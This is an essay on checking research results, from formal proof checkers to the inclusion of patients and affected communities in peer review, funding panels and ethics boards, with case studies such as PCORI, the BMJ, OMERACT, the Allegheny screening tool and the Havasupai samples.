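A recording is also fairly easy to prepare for. An author can rehearse a script that a language model wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. Ten minutes of live questions would reveal more, though scheduling 1,665 calls would be very difficult. The organisers describe all the rules as experiments. FOCS, another leading conference in the field, is asking its community about changes for 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*).

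### Why most empirical results have no such checker

A theorem follows from its axioms, so a computer can check everything that matters to its truth. A finding about patients, cells or prices also depends on what happened in the world. The Lean website lists a library for mathematical statistics, launched in June 2026. With such a library, someone could prove that the average of a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the population average, but Lean could not show that the researchers in a study had drawn their sample at random.

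Computers can still check parts of an empirical paper by rerunning its code, as Schwartz and colleagues' program does for economics. Programmers can go further and prove that the code meets a formal specification. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers of seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software. He expects language models to do much of that work. People then need to check the specification as carefully as they would the statement of a theorem.

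Simple arithmetic can expose some statistical mistakes. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people rated a treatment in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and that the average was 3.51. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 98 gives an average of 3.50 and a total of 99 gives 3.54, so 3.51 is impossible. A program can run this test on thousands of papers. It can also recompute a p-value when a paper reports the figures behind it, and confirm that the cited papers exist.

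The hospital study of heart-failure patients would have passed all these tests. Lean could verify the division behind the study's misleading 28 per cent, and even the program that did the counting. A program could catch the misclassified patients if someone gave it a rule to exclude anyone already back in hospital, but that person would first have to know how the clinic records a missed appointment.

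## What are the arguments for including affected communities?

One argument for asking affected people to review research is that they know things that can make a result more accurate or more useful. In the hospital study, for example, a patient who was on the ward on the day of his supposedly missed check-up could have explained the misleading figure without running any code. Another argument is that people affected by a decision have a claim to a say in it, even if their involvement doesn't improve the result.

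The two arguments call for different reviewers. A journal that includes patients only for their knowledge should look for those who know most, and it can do without patients if a nurse or a database can supply the same facts. But if patients have a right to a say, nobody else can exercise it for them, and the journal has to consider whether the few it picked can represent the rest.

### Sheep farmers and AIDS activists

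After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said the ban would last about three weeks, but the last restrictions didn't end until 2012. The government's scientists had expected the caesium to bind to the soil, where grass couldn't take it up. They relied on research on clay soils, but the Cumbrian fells are largely acid peat, in which caesium stays available to plants.

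The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, and in *May the Sheep Safely Graze?* (1996) he describes what they knew that the scientists didn't. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the less contaminated valley grass for longer, but the farmers knew they had little of this grass and would need it later in the year. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination. The farmers objected that hill sheep used to roaming would not thrive in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

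The farmers were experts on sheep and grass, not on caesium. The forecast's most damaging mistake was about peat, and a soil scientist would have been the best reviewer to catch it. Still, any farmer could have said that the fells weren't clay, if told that the forecast depended on it.

Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how American AIDS activists in the late 1980s, many of whom had the disease, told researchers that desperate patients were breaking the rules of drug trials. These trials often compared a new drug with a placebo and barred participants from taking other medicines. Some patients had chemists test their capsules, and others shared pills so that everyone would get some of the real drug.

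This kind of cheating can hide a drug's benefit. Suppose a drug cuts the rate of a dangerous infection from 40 to 20 per cent. If half of the placebo group secretly takes the drug, that group's rate falls to 30 per cent, and the measured benefit shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. The activists, who had taught themselves a good deal of virology and statistics, argued for looser entry rules and for letting participants take other medicines. Patients would then have less reason to cheat, and the results would apply to more of the people who needed the drug. Some of the trials' statisticians already held similar views, and activists eventually gained seats on the committees that planned the trials.

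Both cases are histories with no comparison group. They show that affected people can spot real problems, but not how often they do.

### Where public involvement can improve a test of AI

Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, extend the argument to evaluations of AI systems. Nathan Matias studies technology and behaviour at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They name five parts of an evaluation that the public can improve: equipoise, measurement, explanation, inference and interpretation.

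In medicine, equipoise means honest uncertainty about which treatment is better. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability*, which summarises the paper, uses the term to mean that people who disagree commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. For example, if residents and police officers design a test of a patrol algorithm together, the side that dislikes the result will find it harder to dismiss.

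Measurement is about whether the numbers capture the right thing. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, by Price, describes a case from Chicago, where the police had long published only their own summaries of complaints against officers. In 2020 a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation, forced the release of the full texts. Hundreds of volunteers helped read and categorise some of them, and data scientists trained a model on the volunteers' categories to sort the rest. The volunteers classified some incidents as sexual assault that the police had labelled as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search. A model trained on the police labels would have learned the same mistake, and testing it against those labels would not have revealed the problem.

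Explanation means working out why a system behaves as it does, which may depend on its users as much as its code. Matias (2023) ran a field experiment to test whether encouraging people to fact-check unreliable news would also change what a recommendation algorithm promoted. Inference means drawing a wider conclusion from patterns in the data, and Matias and Price's example is a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania. Interpretation concerns what a finding means for the people it describes, as when the heart-failure patients explained that they had not forgotten their appointments. Participants in a national survey, *Involving patients and the public In sTatistIcal Analysis pLans (INITIAL)*, rated interpretation and the presentation of harms among the four most important areas for patient involvement in a trial's statistics.

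The evidence that participation improves the science is less clear than Price says. Matias and Price base their argument on a review of earlier research and on cases, several of them their own projects. A case chosen because participation helped can't show how often it helps. In some of the best-known examples of faulty algorithms, people other than those affected found the fault.

### When health costs stood in for health

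Many American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to pick patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs but instead predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a tempting substitute because, as Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it is available in many data sets and needs no cleaning.

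Cost is a poor substitute for medical need if one group gets less care for the same illness. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition for white patients but only $1,500 for Black patients. If a programme admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $6,000, a white patient needs three conditions to qualify and a Black patient needs four. The algorithm may predict costs perfectly and still exclude Black patients who are as sick as the white patients it admits.

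Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected, but would have made up 46.5 per cent without the bias. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. Chakradhar's (2019) *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the new version reduced the bias by 84 per cent, cutting the number of Black patients' chronic conditions that the algorithm failed to account for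 from nearly 50,000 to fewer than 8,000.

Researchers could find this fault because they had the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the patients' medical records. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council claims that the communities most affected by a system are often the first to recognise its problems. They could hardly have done so here, because a patient who didn't get a nurse had no way to know that a healthier patient had outranked her. Even the researchers didn't expect the direction of the bias. Sendhil Mullainathan, the study's senior author, told Chakradhar that if the health system served Black patients badly, one would expect them to be sicker and the algorithm to flag them more.

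Patients might still have helped earlier. If the designers had asked a group of patients whether spending on their care reflected how ill they were, someone would probably have mentioned appointments she couldn't get to or a doctor she didn't trust. An AI system that analyses hospital records today could easily choose the same measure, and a reviewer reading its code and logs would see only that it had predicted cost correctly.

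### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The tool uses county records to estimate how likely the county is to remove a child from home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Under the rules that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and HRDAG audited, a household generally counted as high-risk if anyone in it scored 18 or more. Staff had to investigate high-risk households unless a supervisor overrode the result.

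The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports that these rules would have labelled 33 per cent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. Giving each household the highest score of any member widened the gap. The auditors also retrained the model without juvenile probation records, which marked 27 per cent of Black households and 9 per cent of others. The model's accuracy, measured as the chance that it would rank a child whom the agency later removed above one whom it didn't, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737.

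The county defends the tool mainly on accuracy. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) agrees with two ethicists the county consulted that failing to use the most accurate way of predicting risk would be ethically troubling. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the tool's creators make a similar case for using information about disability. But a gain of 0.002 is a weak reason to keep records that count against so many more Black families, and removing the mental health records made little difference to accuracy either.

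There is also a measurement problem like the one with health costs. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm, but the model predicts removal from the home, which is the agency's own decision. If the agency removes some children needlessly, the model learns to predict those removals too.

Matias and Price use this case to show the value of public involvement, but it is an odd choice. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that the ACLU got involved after the US Justice Department grew concerned about the treatment of parents with disabilities, and then asked HRDAG for an analysis. Complaints from families may have started the process, but the evidence came from analysts working with records, model weights and documents.

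Other researchers, working independently of any agency, asked whether child welfare agencies should use such tools at all. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people who had experience of child welfare agencies as parents, staff or in other roles, mostly in New York and California. Most participants opposed the current predictive tools. They suggested using data to evaluate the agencies and their staff instead, or to direct help to families before anything went wrong. An audit of a tool's accuracy would not have produced these suggestions, because it doesn't examine whether the agency should be predicting which families are dangerous.

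### How much evidence is enough?

The case for including affected communities rests partly on the fact that empirical results are never completely certain, so anyone who acts on one has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

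Suppose an AI system analyses a town's health records and concludes that a solvent in the well water is damaging people's kidneys. Let p be the probability that this is true, C_false the cost of acting on the result if it is false, and C_miss the cost of failing to act if it is true. To keep things simple, correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of closing the well is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of leaving it open is p × C_miss. Closing it is the better choice when

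(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Families who drink the water might rate the harm of a needless closure at 1 and the harm of ignoring a real poison at 4. They should want to act once p is above 0.2. Workers who live outside the town, and whose cannery can't run without the well, might reverse these ratings, which gives a threshold of 0.8.

Suppose both groups accept that p is 0.6. For the families, the expected loss is 0.4 if the well is closed and 2.4 if it stays open. For the workers, it is 1.6 if the well is closed and 0.6 if it stays open. The families should therefore want the well closed and the workers should want it open, though neither group has misread the evidence. Another expert review confirming the 0.6 would not reduce their disagreement.

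The same calculation applies in Allegheny County, where the agency later removes fewer than half of the children with the highest score. If a missed case does four times as much harm as a needless investigation, the agency should investigate when the probability is above 20 per cent, so 40 per cent is ample. If the harms are reversed, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Parents bear much of the harm from a needless investigation, while a child bears most of the harm from a missed case. Stapleton and colleagues understandably excluded anyone under 18, and they recruited only one former foster child and one adoptee. A panel like theirs might set the threshold too high to protect a child in danger.

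The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let other people decide what to do. If so, reviewers could ignore the consequences of error and check only the reported probability. But Heather Douglas shows in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists also make accept-or-reject choices before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, a study of rats exposed to dioxin, pathologists disagreed about which of the same liver slides showed cancer. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as cancer is less likely to miss a poison but more likely to raise a false alarm.

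The people who built the Allegheny tool acknowledged in a footnote that their cut-off for including variables was "rather arbitrary". An AI system may make hundreds of choices like this in one analysis without reporting them.

Under the threshold rule, an official has to ask the families and the workers how much each mistake would harm them, because knowing about kidneys won't tell her. But she could then apply the rule herself, without giving them a vote. The argument for giving them a say needs a further premise, that people shouldn't have to run serious risks on terms that others set for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* applies a similar principle to generative AI, and reports growing agreement that technology companies' employees shouldn't be the only ones to decide what counts as acceptable behaviour.

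### Extending peer review

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz combine the two arguments in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993). When the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and a decision is urgent, they want an "extended peer community" in which people with a stake in the issue help judge the quality of the science and can bring evidence such as local knowledge. The town's well would be a good case. The proposal is less helpful on what to do when the extended community disagrees, as the families and the cannery workers would.

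In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Helen Longino argues that criticism makes science more objective by exposing assumptions that like-minded researchers share without noticing. She says this requires public places for criticism, researchers who change their views in response to it, shared standards for judging it, and rough equality of intellectual authority, so that nobody rejects an argument merely because of who made it.

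Much public involvement in research does not meet the last condition. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* is a randomised trial of ways to talk to surgical patients about AI. Its public advisers improved the wording and influenced the interpretation, but had no authority over the design, outcomes or analysis. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) argues that participation typically starts after others have defined the problem and the criteria for success. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* (Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 121 articles and found few that challenged the authority of experts.

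Involving affected communities earlier would matter more. *Starting a conversation about estimands with public partners involved in clinical trials* reports that members of the public wanted a say in a trial's estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. If the hospital had consulted its heart-failure patients when it was choosing what to estimate, they might have asked it to study whether a nurse's phone call kept people out of hospital.

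### Does being affected make someone an expert?

Harry Collins and Robert Evans think arguments like these can go too far. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they accept that the public has political rights over how society uses technology, but they want to limit technical judgement to people with relevant expertise, whether or not it is certified. The Cumbrian farmers qualify as "experience-based experts" because they knew about sheep, not because the fallout had harmed them. A worried neighbour who kept no sheep would have no technical standing.

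They are largely right about correctness. The families' fear of kidney disease is a good reason to act at a lower probability, but not to raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.9. But nobody can list the relevant experts in advance. Before the hospital study went wrong, no editor would have thought to look for someone who knew how the clinic sent out its letters.

*Expertise as perspectives in dialogue* questions whether a boundary is needed and asks how power affects whose experience counts as expertise. It also describes meetings where people with lived experience get only a consultant's role. A boundary still seems useful for checking a calculation, but Collins and Evans are less helpful on who decides which questions are technical. For example, Allegheny County defended its risk model mostly on accuracy, whereas Stapleton and colleagues asked their participants whether agencies should use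 such models at all.

### Who speaks for a community?

An institution that wants to consult an affected community usually hears from only a few people who had time to come. Moats and Ganguly (2025) argue in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* that no way of choosing and hearing participants is neutral. Focus groups and citizens' assemblies favour loud people and those who take part often. In the 1970s, British public hearings on nuclear power required certain kinds of evidence, which sidelined activists who wanted to argue about the economics of nuclear power rather than its safety.

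The AIDS activists Epstein studied had this problem too. Most of their leaders were white, middle-class gay men, while women and injecting drug users with AIDS did not always want the same things from the trials. As the activists became more expert, they also became less like the patients they spoke for. Affected people also disagree about predictive tools in child welfare. Stapleton and colleagues found mostly opposition, but they recruited about a third of their participants through an organisation for affected parents. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses.

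The review panel for the town's well could include people who would suffer from each kind of mistake, rather than look for a typical member of the community. It could also say openly whom each person can speak for, and publish their disagreements instead of forcing a consensus. A chatbot is not a good substitute for any of these people. It might produce a useful list of worries, but it can't agree to a risk on a resident's behalf, and *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* argues that even a more accurate chatbot could not replace people with lived experience.

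### Results for which the arguments are weak

Both arguments have little force when outsiders have no relevant knowledge and face no serious risk. Pure mathematics is the clearest case. A gap in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't harm the public, and the public couldn't help find it. The people most affected are mathematicians, who already do the reviewing. But a result that made it easy to factor very large numbers could break widely used encryption. The public would then have a strong interest in how and when the result was released, though they still couldn't help check whether it was correct.

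*Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, a review of published work, involved no patients or members of the public because the team expected them to have no relevant knowledge or experience. That is a reasonable ground for excluding them from sorting articles into categories, but it would be less so for deciding which conflicts of interest a hospital may tolerate, since the people who volunteer for its trials bear part of the risk.

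The need for reviewers from affected communities can also change as people find uses for a result. For now, geneticists and statisticians are the right reviewers for Kosmos's suggestion that a genetic variant protects against diabetes through the protein ATF3. If a company proposed a drug based on it, people with diabetes, who would take the drug, could say which side effects they would accept and which improvements would be worth having.

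## Does review by patients and the public change the results?

Patients who review research may raise points that nobody else raised. Those points may not change what a funder pays for or what a journal publishes, and a different decision may not lead to better research. There is a fair amount of evidence on patients' comments, some on funding and publication decisions, and very little on the research itself. Most of this evidence comes from medicine and concerns research that people, not AI, designed and carried out.

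### Patients on funding panels

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a nonprofit that the US Congress authorised in 2010, pays for studies that help patients choose between treatments. PCORI (2013) set the ratio on its review panels at two scientists to one patient and one other stakeholder, who may be a doctor, an insurer or someone from industry. Patients, defined to include unpaid carers and advocates, therefore have about a quarter of the votes. PCORI was still recruiting patient reviewers in April 2026, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Become a PCORI Merit Reviewer* (2026).

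In the first funding round, in November 2012, scientists scored all 480 applications on their own. A second group of 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 other stakeholders then scored applications before and after meeting to discuss them. *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review* (Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues, 2014) reports that only 13 of the 25 applications with the best final scores had been in the scientists' original top 25.

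PCORI had no scientists-only second round for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the other 12 were due to the patients and how many to ordinary disagreement. Given how often the paired NeurIPS committees disagreed, a second group made up entirely of scientists might have changed the list about as much.

In *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, Forsythe, Frank and colleagues analysed 1,312 applications from later rounds, held from 2013 to 2015, of which PCORI funded 121. Before the panels met, scientists gave an average score of 4.9, while patients and other stakeholders each gave 4.2, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The three groups' scores moved closer together after discussion. The scientists' initial rating of technical merit best predicted every group's final scores, including the patients'.

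Applications were also more likely to win funding if patients had rated them highly for their potential to improve care. This is limited evidence that patients influenced the decisions, because the applications they rated highly may have had other strengths that the panel would have rewarded anyway.

Patients seem to have changed their minds more than scientists did. In the 2013 figures, patients moved their score by more than two points on 26 per cent of applications, compared with 16 per cent for scientists. One reviewer told PCORI that some patients censored themselves because "they just felt like they didn't have a right to their opinion". Patients may also have had good reason to change their scores. PCORI did not require them to score technical merit, so a patient might first learn at the meeting that a promising study had too few participants to work, and then give it a worse score.

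*Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research* (Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, 2018) reports 925 survey responses from reviewers, collected over five rounds. In every round, more than 90 per cent of each group agreed that patients and other stakeholders had provided valuable input. Respondents said these reviewers were good at judging whether a study measured what patients care about, and whether its demands on participants were realistic. About 20 reviewers mentioned their lack of technical expertise, and fewer than ten patients or stakeholders complained that scientists dominated the conversation. PCORI staff wrote the survey, though reviewers answered anonymously.

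An older study found almost no effect on scores. In 1995 the US Department of Defense put breast cancer survivors with experience of advocacy on the panels that assessed its breast cancer research. *Quantitative Impact of Including Consumers in the Scientific Review* (Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues, 2002) compares the scores of 2,190 proposals with and without the survivors' votes. The votes left the score unchanged for 76.2 per cent of the proposals, improved it for 15.2 per cent and worsened it for 8.6 per cent. Where the score changed, the difference was a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5 in all but 13 cases.

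The survivors mostly voted as the scientists did, but they also had few votes. The 42 panels had 85 survivors and 638 scientists, or about two survivors and 15 scientists per panel. Suppose scientists give proposal A a 3 and proposal B a 4, where 1 is best, while everyone else gives A a 5 and B a 3. On a panel of 15 scientists and two patients, A wins with an average of 3.2 against 3.9. With PCORI's ratio, B wins with 3.5 against 4.0, as long as the patients and the other stakeholders agree with one another.

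Recalculating the scores without the survivors' votes also misses any influence the survivors had through discussion. If a survivor persuaded six scientists that women would refuse an extra biopsy, the scientists' scores would already reflect her argument, so removing her vote would not change the result.

### What patients add to a journal's reports

Most medical journals don't ask patients to review papers. In *Editors-in-chief perceptions of patients as (co) authors on publications*, 95 of 110 editors said their journal never did. Editors worry that lay reviewers lack basic knowledge of research methods, expect too much of medicine or can't be objective, according to *Community Members as Reviewers of Medical Journal Manuscripts*, a summary from NIMHD, a US government health institute.

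The *BMJ* is the best-known exception. *Introduction of Patient Review Alongside Traditional Peer Review*, by Schroter, Price and colleagues, studied the journal's research papers from 2016, when editors invited at least one patient to review 359 of the 647 papers they sent out. Seven of the eight research editors answered a survey. Five said that patient reviews added "a little" value and two said "a lot", and all seven said that patients occasionally made points the other reviewers had missed. The editors had worked with both kinds of review, so their modest endorsement may be more reliable than the patients' own enthusiasm. The journal still uses patient reviewers, and its patient editor, Doble, says that around 80 per cent of the research papers sent for review also go to someone with lived experience.

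Twenty patient reviewers answered questions about papers that the *BMJ* had sent back for revision. Fifteen thought the authors had dealt with their points, and 12 thought they had raised something important to patients that the other reviewers hadn't. Counting such points by comparing the reports side by side would be more convincing, since reviewers of any kind tend to think well of their own contributions.

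*Research Involvement and Engagement*, a journal run jointly by patients and academics, gives patient and academic reviews equal weight. *Developing the infrastructure for patient review in academic journals* (Staniszewska, Stephens and Flemyng, 2018) reports a survey of patient reviewers that the journal's editors carried out with the *BMJ*. Of 157 respondents, 90 per cent considered adding a patient's or carer's perspective an extremely or very important reason for reviewing. About a quarter had felt little or no confidence during their first review, but this fell to 8 per cent among those who had done more than one. Only 61 per cent found the journals' instructions very helpful. The editors concluded that there was "still much to understand" about how patient review strengthens research.

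PCORI also asks patients to review the final reports of studies it has funded. It eventually publishes every report, so these reviewers can change the wording but not the decision to publish. Miller, Nezgovorova and colleagues examined 13 patient reviews in *Quality of Patient Reviewer Comments and Association With Author and Editor Responses*. When most of the comments in a paragraph were specific and constructive, the odds that the report's authors would respond substantively were four times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 9.6). A direct answer counted as a substantive response even if the authors changed nothing. Editors were no more likely to mention a patient's review when its comments were specific.

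An author can act more easily on a specific comment, such as "patients who work nights could not have attended these sessions", than on a general one, such as "the conclusions seem too optimistic". Training may help reviewers write specific comments. The developers of PCORI's online course report on a BMJ blog that patients who took it became better at recognising which comments would help an author.

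None of these surveys tested whether patients catch mistakes. To test this, researchers could plant errors in a paper, as the *BMJ* did for its ordinary reviewers, but they would need different errors, such as an outcome that nobody with the disease would care about or a treatment schedule that nobody could follow.

### How fatigue entered arthritis trials

The clearest case of patients improving research came from OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology), an international group that has held conferences since 1992 to agree on what trials in rheumatic disease should measure. Its original list for rheumatoid arthritis included swollen joints, tender joints, pain and disability, but not fatigue.

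Patients first took part in 2002. They told the researchers that fatigue was one of the worst parts of rheumatoid arthritis and that trials were ignoring it. Members of the group then reviewed existing questionnaires to see whether any could measure fatigue well enough. *Patient Perspective* (Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues, 2007) reports the resulting recommendation that trials in the disease should measure fatigue alongside the original list wherever possible.

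A trial can find only the benefits it measures. Suppose two drugs reduce joint swelling equally, but only one lets patients get through a working day. A trial that measures only swelling will correctly report that the drugs perform equally on that outcome. A reviewer would find no error in the analysis, but a patient who read the report would still get the wrong advice about which drug to take.

There was no control group, and rheumatologists might eventually have added fatigue without patients' help. But they had left it off the list for ten years, and patients put it on the agenda. The steps from a comment to a decision to a change in what trials record are unusually easy to trace. An AI system that designs a trial from past papers would probably copy those papers' choice of outcomes, including any omissions.

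OMERACT shows that patients can add to a list of outcomes. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', Clinicians' and the Research Communities' Priorities for Treatment Research*, found a gap between the treatments that patients, carers and clinicians want studied and those that researchers test. They used 14 partnerships organised through the James Lind Alliance, a British programme in which these three groups agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18 per cent of the treatments in those questions, compared with 37 per cent of those in non-commercial trials on British registers and 86 per cent of those in commercial ones.

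The commercial figure is not very surprising, because a company must run trials before it can sell a drug, while recommending exercise requires no licence. The 37 per cent is more informative, because public funders and charities pay for many of those trials and could choose differently. Clinicians also helped set the priorities, so the study can't isolate what patients wanted. It shows that a gap existed, but not that patients on a funding panel would close it.

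Patients and researchers may disagree less about principles than about particular choices. In *Embedding stakeholder preferences in setting priorities for health research*, consumers, researchers and funders gave fairly similar weights to four criteria for judging a proposal. They could all agree that a study's design must suit its question and still prefer very different questions. This may be one reason the survivors on the breast cancer panels voted so much like the scientists, since researchers have already decided what to propose by the time a panel meets.

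### Communities that control what researchers publish

Reviewers at a journal or a funder give advice or cast a vote. Some communities want more control than that because researchers have misused their data. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. The members understood that the samples were for diabetes research. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia, which contradicts the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon.

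The tribe found out in 2003, when one of its members, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's presentation at the university and asked whether he had permission to use the blood. The Havasupai sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples.

The findings may have been correct. The tribe objected that nobody had asked whether its members agreed to the research, and a referee checking the genetics would have had no reason to raise this. The same problem could now arise much faster, since an AI system with access to an old dataset can use it to investigate hundreds of new questions in an evening.

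The Navajo Nation has a formal system for preventing this. Its Human Research Review Board took over responsibility for research ethics from the US Indian Health Service in 1996. *Protecting the Navajo People through Tribal Regulation of Research* (Brugge and Missaghian, 2006) explains that the board's written rules are not dramatically different from the federal agency's, but that the board applies them more strictly. It allows no fast-track review and requires researchers to submit every manuscript before publication. It may also ask to review work that would not normally need ethical approval, such as a new analysis of existing data about Navajo people.

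That last power makes the board more relevant to AI-produced results than most ethics committees are. A committee that reviews only plans for collecting data would never see a paper that an AI system wrote from existing records.

A board that can delay or refuse a paper can also suppress a true finding. Suppose researchers study a community's clinics ten times, and six of the studies find a problem. If the community blocks half of the unfavourable papers, three of the seven published papers will report a problem, instead of six out of ten. Each published paper may be sound, but together they will make the clinics look better than they are. Drug companies have distorted the evidence on their own products in a similar way.

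Supporters of community control reply that researchers, universities and journals already decide which findings to publish, and that the Havasupai had no say. This is a good reason to let a community read and correct a paper before publication, but a weaker reason to let its leaders block a paper that embarrasses them, especially if it describes a danger to their own people. A fixed deadline for the community's review and a right to have its objections published alongside the paper would address many of the harms. These measures wouldn't help in a case like the Havasupai's, where the community objected to the use of the samples itself.

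### Lay members of ethics boards

For decades, American law has required research ethics committees, called institutional review boards, to include outsiders. Each board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one who has no other connection with the institution. The same person can fill both roles. A board can't approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present.

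The rule guarantees community members a place on the board, but it doesn't guarantee them much influence. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards*, observed meetings at leading American medical centres and found that community members played a smaller part than other members in reviewing studies. In *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), Klitzman interviewed 46 people who led, administered or sat on review boards. The interviewees were often unclear about what community members were supposed to do and whom they represented.

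A lay member who says little in a meeting may still have led researchers to write a clearer consent form beforehand, because they knew she would read it. Neither study could measure this effect, because every board must have a lay member, so there are no boards without one to compare.

These boards would also miss many AI-produced results. They review plans before a study begins, and the federal rules generally don't count an analysis of records as human-subjects research if nobody can identify the people in them. The hospital study of heart-failure patients might never have reached a board if someone had removed the names first.

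### Tokenism, unrepresentative volunteers and delay

Tokenism means inviting people to take part so that an institution looks inclusive, without letting them affect anything. Sherry Arnstein, who worked on American urban policy, gave the best-known account of it in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She classed consultation as tokenism because people who are only consulted cannot ensure that anyone acts on what they say.

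By this standard, a patient reviewer at a journal is usually a token, but so is every other referee, since the editor decides. A fairer test is whether patients have the same standing as the other reviewers. *The value of the patient and public contribution* reports that Cancer Research UK, a large charity, once had a single patient or public member on its main funding committee, and only as an observer. Each panel now has two, with full votes and the same payment as everyone else. Two votes may still be too few to change many awards, as the breast cancer panels showed, but a voting member can at least demand a reason for the panel's decision.

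Giving patients less to read can also reduce their influence. At the Dutch health funds in *Patient participation in research funding*, patients often received a lay summary instead of the full proposal. Some who received the full proposal focused on technical details outside their role. A summary avoids that problem, but whoever writes it decides what to leave out. In the hospital study, a summary for patients would hardly have mentioned how the system defined a missed appointment, though that was where a patient could have helped most.

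The volunteers are not typical patients either. Everyone on Cancer Research UK's panels has belonged to the same national forum for cancer patients and carers. *Exploring Views on Remuneration for Review*, by Schroter, Harmston and colleagues, reports that most respondents to a December 2024 survey of the *BMJ*'s patient and public reviewers lived in Britain or the United States. Respondents had completed an average of 7.7 reviews, compared with 3.7 for non-respondents, so such surveys probably overstate how much patients enjoy reviewing.

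Experience helps these volunteers follow a paper, which makes them more useful to editors, but a reviewer who has read fifty trials may have forgotten what confuses a newly diagnosed patient. In 2025, the *BMJ* began offering £50 or a journal subscription for each review, partly in response to calls to pay patients for this work. Half of the respondents thought the choice would attract a more diverse group of reviewers. A fifth had concerns, including conflicts of interest and the effect on means-tested benefits. The effect on benefits would be greatest for the people journals find hardest to recruit.

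Patient review seems to cause little delay at journals. Patients at the *BMJ* took an average of 10.5 days to finish a review, and the other reviewers took 13.4. Of the patients whom editors invited, 33% eventually sent a review, compared with 32% of traditional reviewers. But five of the seven editors had trouble finding suitable patients, and five had trouble communicating with them about papers.

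A small trained group could take over some of that work. *Community Members as Reviewers of Medical Journal Manuscripts* (Huml, Albert and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 28 trained, supervised and paid community members. Two medical journals sent 289 manuscripts to scientific reviewers only and another 289 to scientific reviewers and one community member. That came to about ten manuscripts per community member over three and a half years. The trial mainly measured how useful editors found the reviews, what the community members wrote and what authors changed in response. It did not test whether the published findings became more accurate or helped patients more.

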